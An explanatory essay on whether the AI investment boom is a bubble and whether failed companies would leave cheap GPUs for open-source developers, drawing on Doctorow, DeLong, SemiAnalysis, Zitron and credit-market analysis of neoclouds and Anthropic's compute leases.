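# The AI investment boom as a possible bubble, and whether failed companies would leave surplus compute for open-source AI

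## What a bubble is and what "compute" is

The AI investment boom is the surge of spending on chips, data centres and electricity that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026), four of the largest American technology companies planned, as of autumn 2026, to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion that year, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. Many observers think the spending is a speculative bubble, and some of them see a benefit if it bursts. The telecom companies that collapsed around 2001 left behind fibre-optic cable that others used cheaply for years, and an AI collapse might likewise leave cheap hardware for scientists, small firms and open-source AI developers. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of finance, computing and who owns the chips.

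### Bubbles and overinvestment

People buy food to eat it, but they buy a house or a share partly in the hope of selling it for more. The theory of bubbles starts from this difference (CORE Econ, *Assets and price bubbles*). *Why Bubbles Occur* (Barlevy, 2025), a survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, defines a bubble as a gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value. Fundamental value is the sum of the payments the asset should make to its owner over its life, each reduced by the interest the owner could have earned while waiting for it.

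A share that pays $5 a year forever has a fundamental value of $100 when the interest rate is 5%, because $100 lent at 5% also yields $5 a year. If the share sells for $160, the extra $60 is a bubble. A buyer could instead lend the $160 and earn $8 in a year. The share pays only $5, so its price must rise to $163 for the buyer to do as well. The bubble then grows from $60 to $63, or 5%. Barlevy derives the general rule that, in a world without uncertainty, a bubble must grow at the rate of interest for as long as it lasts. Anyone who holds the share therefore depends on a later buyer who will pay more.

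If everybody knew the last day on which a share could trade and agreed on what it was worth, nobody would overpay on that day. Knowing this, nobody would overpay the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so no bubble would form. Barlevy thinks bubbles most plausibly come from disagreement. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced may still be rational to buy it, expecting to sell it to someone more optimistic.

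Economists do not all use the word this way; *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) documents many definitions. Econlib, an online economics reference, counts the expected resale price as part of fundamental value, so by its definition a buyer who rightly expects to find someone willing to pay more has not overpaid. In ordinary speech, a bubble is a boom that ends in a crash. Barlevy objects to this popular usage, citing a study by Greenwood and colleagues of American industries between 1928 and 2012. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares more than doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the market. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years. In the other 19, prices kept rising, by an average of 46% over two years. A steep climb in AI shares is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that they are overpriced. Barlevy's definition is more useful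 for AI because it ties value to income, though nobody can observe that value directly and formal tests have to estimate it indirectly.

Overinvestment differs from a bubble. It means building more physical capacity, such as machines and buildings, than customers will pay for at a price that covers its cost, whatever happens to share prices. A bubble can cause overinvestment because, as Barlevy notes, a price above fundamental value rewards people for creating assets that cost more than they are worth. If investors will pay $2 for every dollar a company spends on a data centre, its managers can sell shares to fund construction and leave existing shareholders richer on paper, even if the data centre will earn back only 70 cents per dollar spent.

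A share-price bubble and overbuilding can each happen without the other. Yahoo's shares traded at $240 at the beginning of 2000 and $30 a year later, according to Econlib, but a fall like that does not in itself affect how well a company's servers run. A company with modestly priced shares can also spend its own profits on capacity that nobody turns out to want, and five companies can each build enough to serve the same customers.

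*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes a sharp sell-off in AI shares in 2026, a year in which the rent for AI chips rose. If investors had been selling because of a glut of chips, rents should have fallen too. Over the same months, cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic sharply lowered the price users pay for AI. Phillips concludes that the industry's costs are running further ahead of its prices. Companies that rent chips can therefore fail to earn back the rent even when chips are scarce.

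### What the chips do

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first developed to draw images for video games and now made mostly by Nvidia. Unlike an ordinary processor, which handles a few complicated tasks in quick succession, a GPU does thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once. This suits AI because a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and using the model means multiplying the input by those numbers through layer after layer. Owners rent out GPUs by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 are successive generations, and the H200 is an H100 with more memory. Google and Amazon design rival chips, the TPU and Trainium respectively.

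Training sets a model's weights. Engineers feed the model text and have it predict each next token, a word or fragment of a word. They measure the error, shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeat over trillions of tokens. The GPUs divide the work and must exchange results at every step, so a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, with very fast links between them, for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for a user. The weights stay fixed and requests do not depend on each other, so an operator can spread the work over many separate servers, each with just enough GPUs to hold the model in memory.

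How useful surplus GPUs would be depends partly on how they are connected. Ten thousand GPUs in one data center with fast connections between them can train a large model, but the same GPUs scattered over a thousand sites are good mainly for inference and small experiments. Developers sell inference by the token, whereas training brings in no revenue until someone pays to use the model.

### Open weights and open source

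An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, so its users can rent GPUs anywhere and don't need the company that trained it. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) reports that the cheapest open-weight model completes a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a closed model of similar measured ability. Users who run the model themselves on rented chips can produce a million tokens of output for between $0.12 and $0.35. This assumes the chips are always busy, and the cost per token doubles if they are busy only half the time. Ornn, which publishes price indexes for compute, wrote the paper to argue that open models prolong the working life of older GPUs.

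The owner of a downloaded model can also adjust it by training it a little further on new examples, but cannot tell from the weights how they were produced. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore requires more than the weights in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and for that they need the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must describe data they cannot legally share, but need not release it. Few well-known models meet the definition. In January 2025 the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open-source practice in organisations, listed Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the models that did not comply,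 and OLMo, Pythia and BLOOM among its examples of open-source AI.

The two kinds of openness require very different amounts of compute. Running an open-weight model takes inference, which a small firm can afford. Rebuilding an open-source model from its published recipe takes training, and a researcher with eight GPUs could not train a large model even with the whole recipe and the right to use it. Cheap hardware would have to be plentiful and concentrated in one place before that right was of much use.

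### Where a dollar goes

Companies seldom own the chips that their AI products run on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a well-documented example because it published a prospectus for its share offering in October 2026.

Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in spring 2026 and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, Fortune (2026) reported. In return, Amazon receives a financial stake but no claim on any particular chip. A lender would receive a promise of repayment, often backed by collateral, meaning assets it may take if the borrower defaults.

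Anthropic spends much of its revenue on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, compute cost it $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It rents nearly all of this capacity. In the first half of the year it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while the leases it had signed but not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Even under its newer plan, Anthropic Direct, in which it contracts for chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings, it leases the chips.

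The next company in the chain usually owns the chip. It may be a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent). Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's chips and cloud, so money Amazon invests in Anthropic can return to Amazon as revenue. When a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees its own customer, the arrangement is called circular financing. It makes demand hard to judge from outside, since some of the customer's money came from the supplier.

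The owner may also be a neocloud, a younger company such as CoreWeave or Nebius that mainly rents out GPUs, usually bought with borrowed money. The neocloud owns the chips, but its lenders may have a claim on them. Nvidia keeps no title to the chips it sells, but it often helps support these deals. As Parekh (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, its investments in neoclouds cover the part of the purchase that lenders will not finance, and it has promised to pay some landlords if their tenants default. By Nvidia's July quarter, these guarantees and other commitments totaled as much as $164.5 billion.

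A third sort of owner is the special-purpose vehicle, a company created to hold one set of assets. In mid-2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for one, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The vehicle buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Forkast reports that its senior lenders rely on the credit of the chip company Broadcom, not on Anthropic's.

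The building has its own owner. TeraWulf, for instance, signed a twenty-year lease in July 2026 as Anthropic's landlord for about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky campus, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The last party is the power supplier, which owns generators but no chips and wants a customer for decades. Global Data Center Hub points out that some of Anthropic's power and building agreements run for 20 years while its equipment leases from Broadcom run for five, so the electricity contract will outlast several generations of hardware. Some of these agreements oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

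If a developer at Anthropic's place in this chain failed, it would leave behind a great deal of unpaid rent and very little hardware.

### Cheap, idle and obtainable

Surplus compute is working capacity that nobody can rent out or use profitably enough to recover its cost. People discussing a surplus after a crash often conflate cheap compute, idle compute, and compute that outsiders can get, though each can occur without the others.

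Whether compute has become cheaper depends on the starting date. In late November 2026 SpaceX, which owns large clusters of Nvidia GPUs, cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) from $15 or more per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. But a B200 cost more to rent than it had at the end of summer. Dmytro Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report of early December, gives Ornn's price as $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier, and the research firm SemiAnalysis's price as $6.62, up from $5.52. An owner who cuts a price that scarcity had raised may also still make a good profit, in which case there is no surplus.

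Some idle chips are in warehouses waiting for electricity, as Sterling reports, and nobody can use them until they have power. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* similarly distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity with power and permits. Other chips have power but are not being used. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, shows how this could happen, since Anthropic must pay for its compute for years while its customers can leave at any time. This has begun on a small scale. Brokers told The Information for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* in December 2026 that some start-ups had taken on more servers than they could use.

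Whether an outsider can get the compute depends on the owner's terms and on the law. Anthropic decided in November not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX kept the chips and offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, some 23% below the market rate. At that price, a server with eight GPUs would cost about $29,000 a month, which a university laboratory might be able to afford, while the whole cluster would cost about $2.2 billion a year. A laboratory therefore benefits only if SpaceX or a broker rents out a small part of the cluster for a short time. The law can also exclude some users. New American rules in November barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, and the head of one neocloud guessed that this would return perhaps a gigawatt of capacity to the market for other customers.

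A crash might lower rents only for tenants large enough to take a whole cluster. It might also leave a bankrupt neocloud's servers switched off while its creditors argue. The hope inspired by the telecom precedent therefore depends on which of these conditions a crash would produce, and for whom.

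## The case that a crash would leave cheap hardware and free models

The best-known advocate of this idea is Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and technology critic. He expects the AI companies to fail and thinks the public could salvage useful things from them, but he does not think this would justify the boom. Other writers go further and argue that a bubble's benefits to society can make up for its investors' losses.

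### Doctorow on salvage

In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, a December 2023 essay for *Locus*, Doctorow argued that some technology bubbles leave something behind and others leave nothing. The dotcom bubble left a lot. In San Francisco in 2001 he saw a start-up founder selling servers on the pavement for $250 each, or $1,000 a rack. Doctorow thought the people mattered more than the machines. The boom had drawn in millions of young people, many of them from the arts and humanities, and had paid for their training in HTML, Perl and Python. When it ended, they could build what they liked on cheap servers in cheap offices. WorldCom, a telecom company that collapsed in a huge accounting fraud, left underground fibre-optic cable. He expected cryptocurrency to leave almost nothing except some programmers who had learned Rust, a language suited to secure software.

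He was unsure where AI belonged but leaned towards pessimism. Even a buyer who got a bankrupt company's model and servers for pennies on the dollar, escaped its copyright suits and hired its engineers at ordinary wages would face a large electricity bill for every query. The servers would stay on only if customers paid enough to cover the bills. Uses in which mistakes do little harm, such as drawing characters for a role-playing game, bring in little money. When mistakes are dangerous, as in reading X-rays, a person has to check every result, so AI makes the work better but more expensive, and few customers want that. If total revenue fell short, the giant models would shut down. Small models that run on ordinary computers would remain, as would many people who had learned to handle data. He worried about even the small models, because developers had derived them from the big ones and might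 have nothing to derive better ones from.

That list of survivors doesn't include chips, but Doctorow put them first in *The AI that we'll have after AI*, an October 2025 post on his blog Pluralistic. He expected a crash to leave GPUs at fire-sale prices, skilled statisticians looking for work, and open models that nobody had yet made efficient. He calls these models open source, though by stricter definitions many of them, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight.

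Doctorow argues that the free models could be made to run on less compute. The American companies that released them had little reason to do this, because they were raising money by showing investors how much compute they needed. American export rules, meanwhile, kept the most powerful chips from Chinese developers, who had to economise, and DeepSeek's model used a fraction of the resources of its American rivals. After a crash, Doctorow argues, everyone would have to optimise models in the same way, because a ruined economy could not afford new advanced chips. He was already running several models on a laptop with no GPU. He also described the engineer Pete Warden's demonstration of a voice assistant for a dishwasher, which answers questions from the machine's manual. It runs on a chip costing a few dollars and never connects to the internet.

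At the Seattle Public Library that month, he asked the audience what they would do if GPUs cost 10 cents on the dollar, GeekWire reported. His own examples were modest. One was searching hours of podcasts for a quotation. Another came from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that worked with Innocence Project New Orleans. The group used language models to find wording typical of arrest reports in cases that ended in exoneration, then searched many more reports for that wording. This sped up the lawyers' work on new cases.

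In *Bubbles are REALLY evil*, a blog post from May 2026, Doctorow described the thesis of his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (June 2026) as the difference between bubbles that leave a residue and bubbles that leave ashes. In 2023 he had left open which kind AI was, but he now thought it would leave a residue, "more like Worldcom". He expected the data centres and their chips to remain after a crash, so people could start projects on a credit card, as they had in the early 2000s, when the wave of websites known as Web 2.0 grew out of the dotcom crash.

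Doctorow still expects most of the giant models to disappear because keeping their data centres running will not be profitable, as he argued in *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, a January 2026 essay for the *Guardian*. According to a review of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, he also predicts, and hopes for, small open models that people run on their own machines. His old worry about electricity therefore still applies to the giant models, but he now expects other people to use the same chips for smaller tasks.

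Doctorow does not think these benefits make the bubble worthwhile. His house in Burbank gets its internet connection over old WorldCom fibre, but he thinks the world would have been better off without the fraud that paid for it. In the May 2026 post, he argues that small savers bear the cost of the bubble because American pensions now depend on the stock market, and seven AI companies make up 35% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A crash, he argues, would wipe out retirement savings, retired people would stop spending, governments would cut budgets, and voters would turn to authoritarian politicians. He expects to salvage something from the crash, but he opposes prolonging the bubble so that there is more to salvage, and wants it to burst as soon as possible.

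### Bubbles that might repay their cost

The more optimistic view draws on the economist Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she counts five since the 1770s, from mechanised cotton to computing, and divides each into two periods. Financiers lead the first, which she calls installation. Dissatisfied with returns from older industries, they bid up shares in new ones until prices no longer reflect earnings, and they pay for canals, railways or cables well ahead of demand. The second period, deployment, follows a crash. Producers then take the lead, and the whole economy learns to use what the financiers built.

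Speculation funds infrastructure that cautious investors would not. A railway is of little use until it reaches many towns, so an investor who wants steady dividends will wait for the traffic. A speculator who hopes to sell the shares next year need not wait, so the line gets built.

Perez thinks the deployment period follows a crash only if governments change the rules so that money goes into production and not back into speculation. In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, she placed AI within the computing revolution that began in the 1970s and did not count it as a sixth revolution. Reading the AI boom as a new installation period therefore extends her theory.

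Byrne Hobart, who writes a finance newsletter, and Tobias Huber come closer to recommending bubbles. In *Boom* (2024) they argue that rich countries have become too cautious to attempt large projects, and that a bubble can make them bolder. They defend bubbles that are bets on a sharp break with the past, unlike the American housing bubble of the 2000s, which was a bet that the world would go on as before. In their view such bubbles, like the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, create a shared conviction that gets many people to build different parts of the same future at once. Each part makes the others less risky, so a chip factory makes sense if somebody is building data centres, and a data centre makes sense if somebody is training models. On this account much of the benefit comes from what people build and learn during the boom, so it does not depend on a bankruptcy sale.

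Some of the people funding the AI boom take a milder view. According to GeekWire, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella both expect some pullback, then a recovery that brings society large benefits.

The economic historian Brad DeLong (2025) applies this optimism to an AI crash most fully in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, whose title also mentions "an Awful Lot of Useful Compost". He argues that Google, Facebook and Amazon are spending on AI to defend their monopolies in search, social networks and shopping, rather than to profit from AI itself, and will spend whatever that takes. Companies that hope to sell AI must therefore compete with rivals who give it away. He compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Netscape, which tried in the 1990s to make its web browser a substitute for Windows, until Microsoft put a free browser into Windows.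 In his account, once investors recognize this competition, they take their profits and panic follows.

DeLong takes his account of the aftermath from a piece on FT Alphaville, a *Financial Times* blog, which he quotes at length. In that account, companies fail and shareholders lose their money, but "underfunded labs, studios, factories and faculties" inherit GPU clusters, better power grids and millions of repositories of open code. The boom would not produce a superhuman machine, but it might lead to better weather forecasts and some new antibiotics.

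A low resale price spares the next owner most of the cost that the first owner had to recover. Suppose a server costs $300,000, works for five years and needs $15,000 a year for electricity and upkeep. Leaving out interest, its buyer must earn $75,000 a year to break even. If the buyer goes bankrupt at once and a university gets the server for $30,000, the university pays only $21,000 a year. Most of that is the unchanged $15,000 for running the server, which is why electricity mattered so much to Doctorow in 2023.

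DeLong expects the outcome to resemble the crash of 2000 as long as shareholders, not lenders, finance most of the building. Losses can spread when a lender who is not repaid is unable to repay others, whereas shareholders who lose everything are simply poorer. A few days later he reposted an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith (2025), *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, with an introduction comparing two ways the boom could disappoint. In one, modelled on the railway panic of 1873, financing runs out before profits arrive and the industry needs about five years to recover. In the other, AI resembles the airlines, a very useful industry in which competition keeps prices too low for much profit. DeLong thought the airline outcome more likely.

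### The argument in six premises

Put in order, the case for a useful crash has six premises. Its advocates argue for some of them and take others for granted.

1. The industry is spending more than its revenue can repay. In October 2025 Doctorow's post set most of a trillion dollars of capital expenditure against revenue of $45 billion a year for the whole industry. Both figures have aged. By July 2026 Doctorow, in *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, put the spending above $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic alone had taken in revenue at a rate of about $46 billion a year in the second quarter. He also explains why companies would overspend. As he told Ars Technica for *How to burst the AI bubble* in June 2026, a company that has saturated its market must persuade investors that it can still grow, because investors pay far more per dollar of earnings for a growing company. DeLong reaches the same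 premise through competition from free products.

2. Companies therefore fail. Doctorow argues that the number of giant models still online after the crash could be zero. DeLong sees no route to large profits for OpenAI or Anthropic, but in his account Google, Facebook and Amazon have other profits to live on. Both take for granted that enough of the companies that fail will own chips, and not merely rent them.

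3. The hardware of the failed companies sells for far less than it cost. Doctorow supports this by analogy, with the $250 servers of 2001 and the fibre that AT&T bought cheaply from WorldCom. DeLong takes it over from FT Alphaville, which speaks of GPU clusters that their owners have written off.

4. The hardware still works and suits other uses. Doctorow's statements about wear pull in different directions. To show that companies could not recover their costs in time, he wrote in October 2025 that GPUs last only two to three years. In May 2026 he wrote that they would last longer if owners stopped running them as hard as they can go. He argues for other uses from examples such as the exoneration project. DeLong expects the clusters to be good at sorting and classifying very large sets of data.

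5. Open-source developers can buy or rent the hardware. This has the least argument behind it. Doctorow relies on his memory of the early 2000s, when servers and offices were cheap enough for people to pay for projects out of their own pockets. The Alphaville passage has the spoils "trickle down" to laboratories and faculties.

6. Open models are good enough to build on. Doctorow defends this at length, with DeepSeek and the models on his laptop. Others make a stronger claim. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a paper of March 2026 by Jared James Grogan, who writes that open models have reached frontier performance, meaning the level of the best closed ones, and that training a large model no longer protects a company from its rivals.

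Good open models may also help cause the crash. In December 2025, Techdirt's *When People Realize How Good The Latest Chinese Open Source Models Are* suggested that free Chinese models could pop the bubble. Customers who can run a good model for the price of the chips and electricity will not pay much more for a closed one, and the companies selling closed models have to earn back their spending. An early sign came in 2025, when the release of DeepSeek's chatbot took about $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day, though Nvidia later recovered. *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst* (Kilian, 2026) reports that Doctorow recounts this episode in his book.

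The free models do not depend on the cheap hardware. The data scientist Max Woolf wrote, in a passage that Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quoted in May, that the collapse of OpenAI would not end language models, because people find them useful now. Anyone who has downloaded a model keeps it no matter which company goes bankrupt, and Doctorow's laptop can run one without surplus chips. Cheap chips would mainly help developers who want to train a large model or run one for many users.

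## The cases against a useful surplus

People who doubt Doctorow and DeLong's salvage idea also disagree with one another. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects demand for compute to stay ahead of supply, which would leave little to salvage. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and harsh critic of the industry, agrees with Doctorow that AI is a bubble but doubts that anyone will want the chips afterwards. Elon Musk and Patrick Feeley, who writes about credit markets, expect many companies to fail and a few strong ones to buy what the failed companies leave.

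### A shortage that lasts

By March 2026 almost nobody could rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). When the firm looked for as few as 64 of the older chips, half the providers it asked had none. Rent on a one-year H100 contract had risen almost 40% in five months. Some customers were renewing contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and others had begun subletting parts of their clusters. Six months earlier, most observers had expected rents on older chips to fall because the newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply.

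SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to rising demand and slow growth in supply. Demand rose because AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, use far more tokens than a person typing questions, and because people began generating images and video in bulk. Open-weight models also added to demand. Supply grew more slowly than planned because memory prices soared, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters. The big AI laboratories also renewed the leases on their old clusters, so few H100s came back onto the market.

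Old clusters coming off lease are the hardware Doctorow hopes the public will get. SemiAnalysis agrees with him on premise 4, that older chips stay useful, and for that reason rejects premise 3, that they will sell for a small fraction of their cost. If a chip is good enough for a university to want, its owner can usually still rent it out. The public would get useful hardware at a low price only if rents settled in a middle range. For the $300,000 server in the earlier example, rent would have to fall well below the $75,000 a year that repays the first buyer, while the machine's work remained worth more than the $15,000 a year it costs to run.

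SemiAnalysis thinks rents are far from such a fall. It estimates that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost their users, so prices could rise a great deal before users cut back. Its founder, Dylan Patel, went further on a podcast run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Long Yue reported in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn that Patel said the shortage would persist because each better model adds useful tasks faster than the world adds compute. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to need data centres drawing more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

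Patel also said that the cost of inference at a given level of quality falls about sixty-fold a year. If users kept asking for the same things, there would be an enormous glut, because a year later they could buy the same answers for a sixtieth of the price. His forecast therefore depends entirely on users moving to harder tasks and more expensive models as quickly as the old tasks get cheap. They did so in early 2026, but the forecast needs them to do so every year until 2030, which is a much stronger claim.

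The best evidence that sceptics misjudge this sort of growth is a review of past predictions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems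 to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important problems by October.

This record is a reason to be less confident in premise 1, that the industry is spending more than its revenue can repay. But Todd scored forecasts of capability and revenue, not profit. He also found that one group, the leaders of the AI companies, had mostly been slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Their plans determine how many chips the industry orders, and a company that has borrowed to build a data centre may not survive if the customers it was counting on arrive a year late. Todd also thinks his own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may have been too high.

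Shortages can produce gluts, too, because all the hardware that companies order in a panic eventually arrives, often at about the same time. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds ordering hardware early because they expect prices to rise, which tightens supply and pushes prices up again. It offers this as a reason for rents to keep climbing, and it compares the pattern with the shortage of 2023 and 2024. After that shortage, H100 rents went through a long decline, and by October 2025 they had more than halved on SemiAnalysis's own index.

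Much of the new data-centre capacity should arrive in 2027. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in October that the world would add about 50 gigawatts in 2027. By SemiAnalysis's ratio of chips to power, that is enough for about 24 million of Nvidia's GB300s, a later Blackwell chip. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed about 25 gigawatts, and they replied with a picture of 40 campuses, already well advanced, that together add up to nearly 25 gigawatts. They suggest that the shortage could then move from buildings to chips. If they are right about the buildings but wrong about demand, 2027 would bring a surplus they do not expect. Within weeks of their forecast, sellers of Nvidia servers were facing what The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* calls "a sudden overhang of supply". It is too early to tell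 whether that was temporary or the start of a longer downturn.

SemiAnalysis helps AI laboratories find GPUs and arranges some of the deals that go into its rental price index, so it sees prices that few others see. It sells the full index to institutions, and companies including CoreWeave, Microsoft and OpenAI have donated more than $50 million of hardware for its benchmark of inference costs. Its income therefore depends on the rental market staying active.

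### Chips for the landfill

Zitron thinks the comparison with the dot-com crash is too favorable to AI. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) wrote in September that he feared GPUs "may end up like the millions of unsold copies" of *E.T.*, a video game well known for its commercial failure. Atari buried unsold copies of it in the New Mexico desert in 1983. Zitron did not forecast this outcome for GPUs or estimate a resale price, but his fear conflicts with premise 4, that the hardware will still work and suit other uses.

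His reason is that he believes a large share of the chips Nvidia has sold have never run. He argues that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from cloud companies buying chips speculatively and then taking years to install them. His main example is Microsoft. His investigation with the *Guardian* found that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips, which he estimates draw about two gigawatts. Bloomberg later reported that only about two of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of capacity centred on AI chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that chips were "sitting in inventory" because he had nowhere to plug them in.

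The two-gigawatt figure counts only what Microsoft is running, so it doesn't show how many more chips are still in boxes. If Zitron is right about the boxes, his account is compatible with SemiAnalysis's account of a shortage. Working GPUs can be scarce while uninstalled ones pile up, and rent will be high for as long as the buildings are late. The two accounts differ about 2027, when SemiAnalysis thinks finished buildings may wait for chips, whereas on Zitron's account the chips are already there and ageing. A GPU installed after three years in a box has to compete with much newer ones that do more work for the same electricity.

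Uninstalled chips are a poor match for the cartridges, though, because nobody wanted to play *E.T.* at any price, while customers in 2026 were queuing for H100s that had been running for years. An unused H100 would have no wear, which makes it better salvage than a used one. The greater obstacle is who owns the chips. Zitron has always said that the hyperscalers will survive, including in Bateman and Zitron (2025), *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*. If he is right, Microsoft would be under no pressure to sell its uninstalled chips, and premise 2, that the owners of the chips will fail, would not hold for the largest owners.

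The other half of Zitron's case is that AI products are unprofitable. In that conversation, in November 2025, he said that investors in AI data centres needed them to stay full at top rates forever, or the whole thing would fall apart. According to documents he had seen, OpenAI spent $12.4 billion on inference between the start of 2024 and September 2025, which he put at two or three times its revenue. He dismissed falling prices as a subsidy from investors and doubted that any AI company covered even the cost of running its models.

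By December 2026 Zitron was stressing how few customers the cloud companies depend on. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in about $34 billion from AI in its last financial year, $24.1 billion of it from OpenAI, and spent about $115 billion on capital expenditure. OpenAI and Anthropic also account for more than a trillion dollars of the future revenue that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have under contract. If those two cannot pay, Zitron argues, the cloud companies are left with obligations that nobody outside can measure. In October, *AI Had Better Work Out* (Zitron, 2026) argued that the same risk extends to household savings, because nine companies tied to AI made up about 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology-heavy shares.

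Parts of the 2025 argument have not held up. Zitron told Bateman that models had stopped improving, but the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, soon reached 40% and, according to Todd, was 94% by September 2026. Anthropic spent less than half its revenue on compute, including both training and inference, in the second quarter of 2026. Zitron also said that only an enormous fall in the cost of running models could change his mind. Patel reports such a fall, sixty-fold a year, measured by running models on more than 15 types of chip, so the objection about subsidised prices does not apply. Zitron's point about concentration is stronger, because it depends on whether two companies can honour very large contracts, and their rapid growth so far does not prove they can.

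Even if AI products never earn back the original investment, salvage could still work, because the next owner would have much less to recover. Losses support Doctorow's claim that AI companies will fail. To refute his claim that what they leave behind will be useful, Zitron would have to show that the chips would be useless at any price. So far he has supported this with an analogy and much less evidence than he gives about the companies' finances.

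His financial interests conflict. He sells a $70-a-year newsletter about the finances of what he calls the AI bubble. He also earns part of his living by publicising AI companies, according to a profile excerpted by Longreads (2025), and he rarely discusses this.

### A sale to the strongest

On October 25, 2026, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote on X that neoclouds were disorganised and hyperscalers slow, which would leave compute stranded in 2027. Elon Musk replied that debt markets had nearly stopped lending to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" for the more than 200 neoclouds, and added that his company SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion to buy GPUs.

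Musk competes with the companies he was describing. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so a lender or customer who believed his warning would have a reason to drop a neocloud and deal with SpaceX. Palihapitiya owns land with power already connected, which would gain value if his own forecast came true. Musk's warning also doesn't show that a strong balance sheet protects a company renting out GPUs from a glut, since Parekh reported that SpaceX was cutting its own rents about a month later.

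Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, explained the reasoning behind Musk's claim on the same day. Feeley, who says he holds no direct position in the companies he names, argues that lenders want a source of repayment that does not depend on the price of compute, and that neoclouds have none. When that price falls, a neocloud's revenue, its customers and the chips it pledged as collateral all weaken together. SpaceX, by contrast, can repay its loan from satellite internet subscriptions and rocket launches.

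He illustrates this with invented figures. A company buys a $1 billion cluster with $700 million of debt, and the cluster's resale value falls at the rate rents have fallen in the past. Two years later the cluster is worth about $430 million, and the company still owes $700 million if it has repaid nothing. It can carry on while its customers pay and its lenders renew the loan. If the lenders refuse, it fails when the loan comes due, even if every chip is rented out. Companies could therefore fail in large numbers (premise 2) without demand falling short (premise 1). The hardware would still have paying customers, and anyone with cash could take over serving them.

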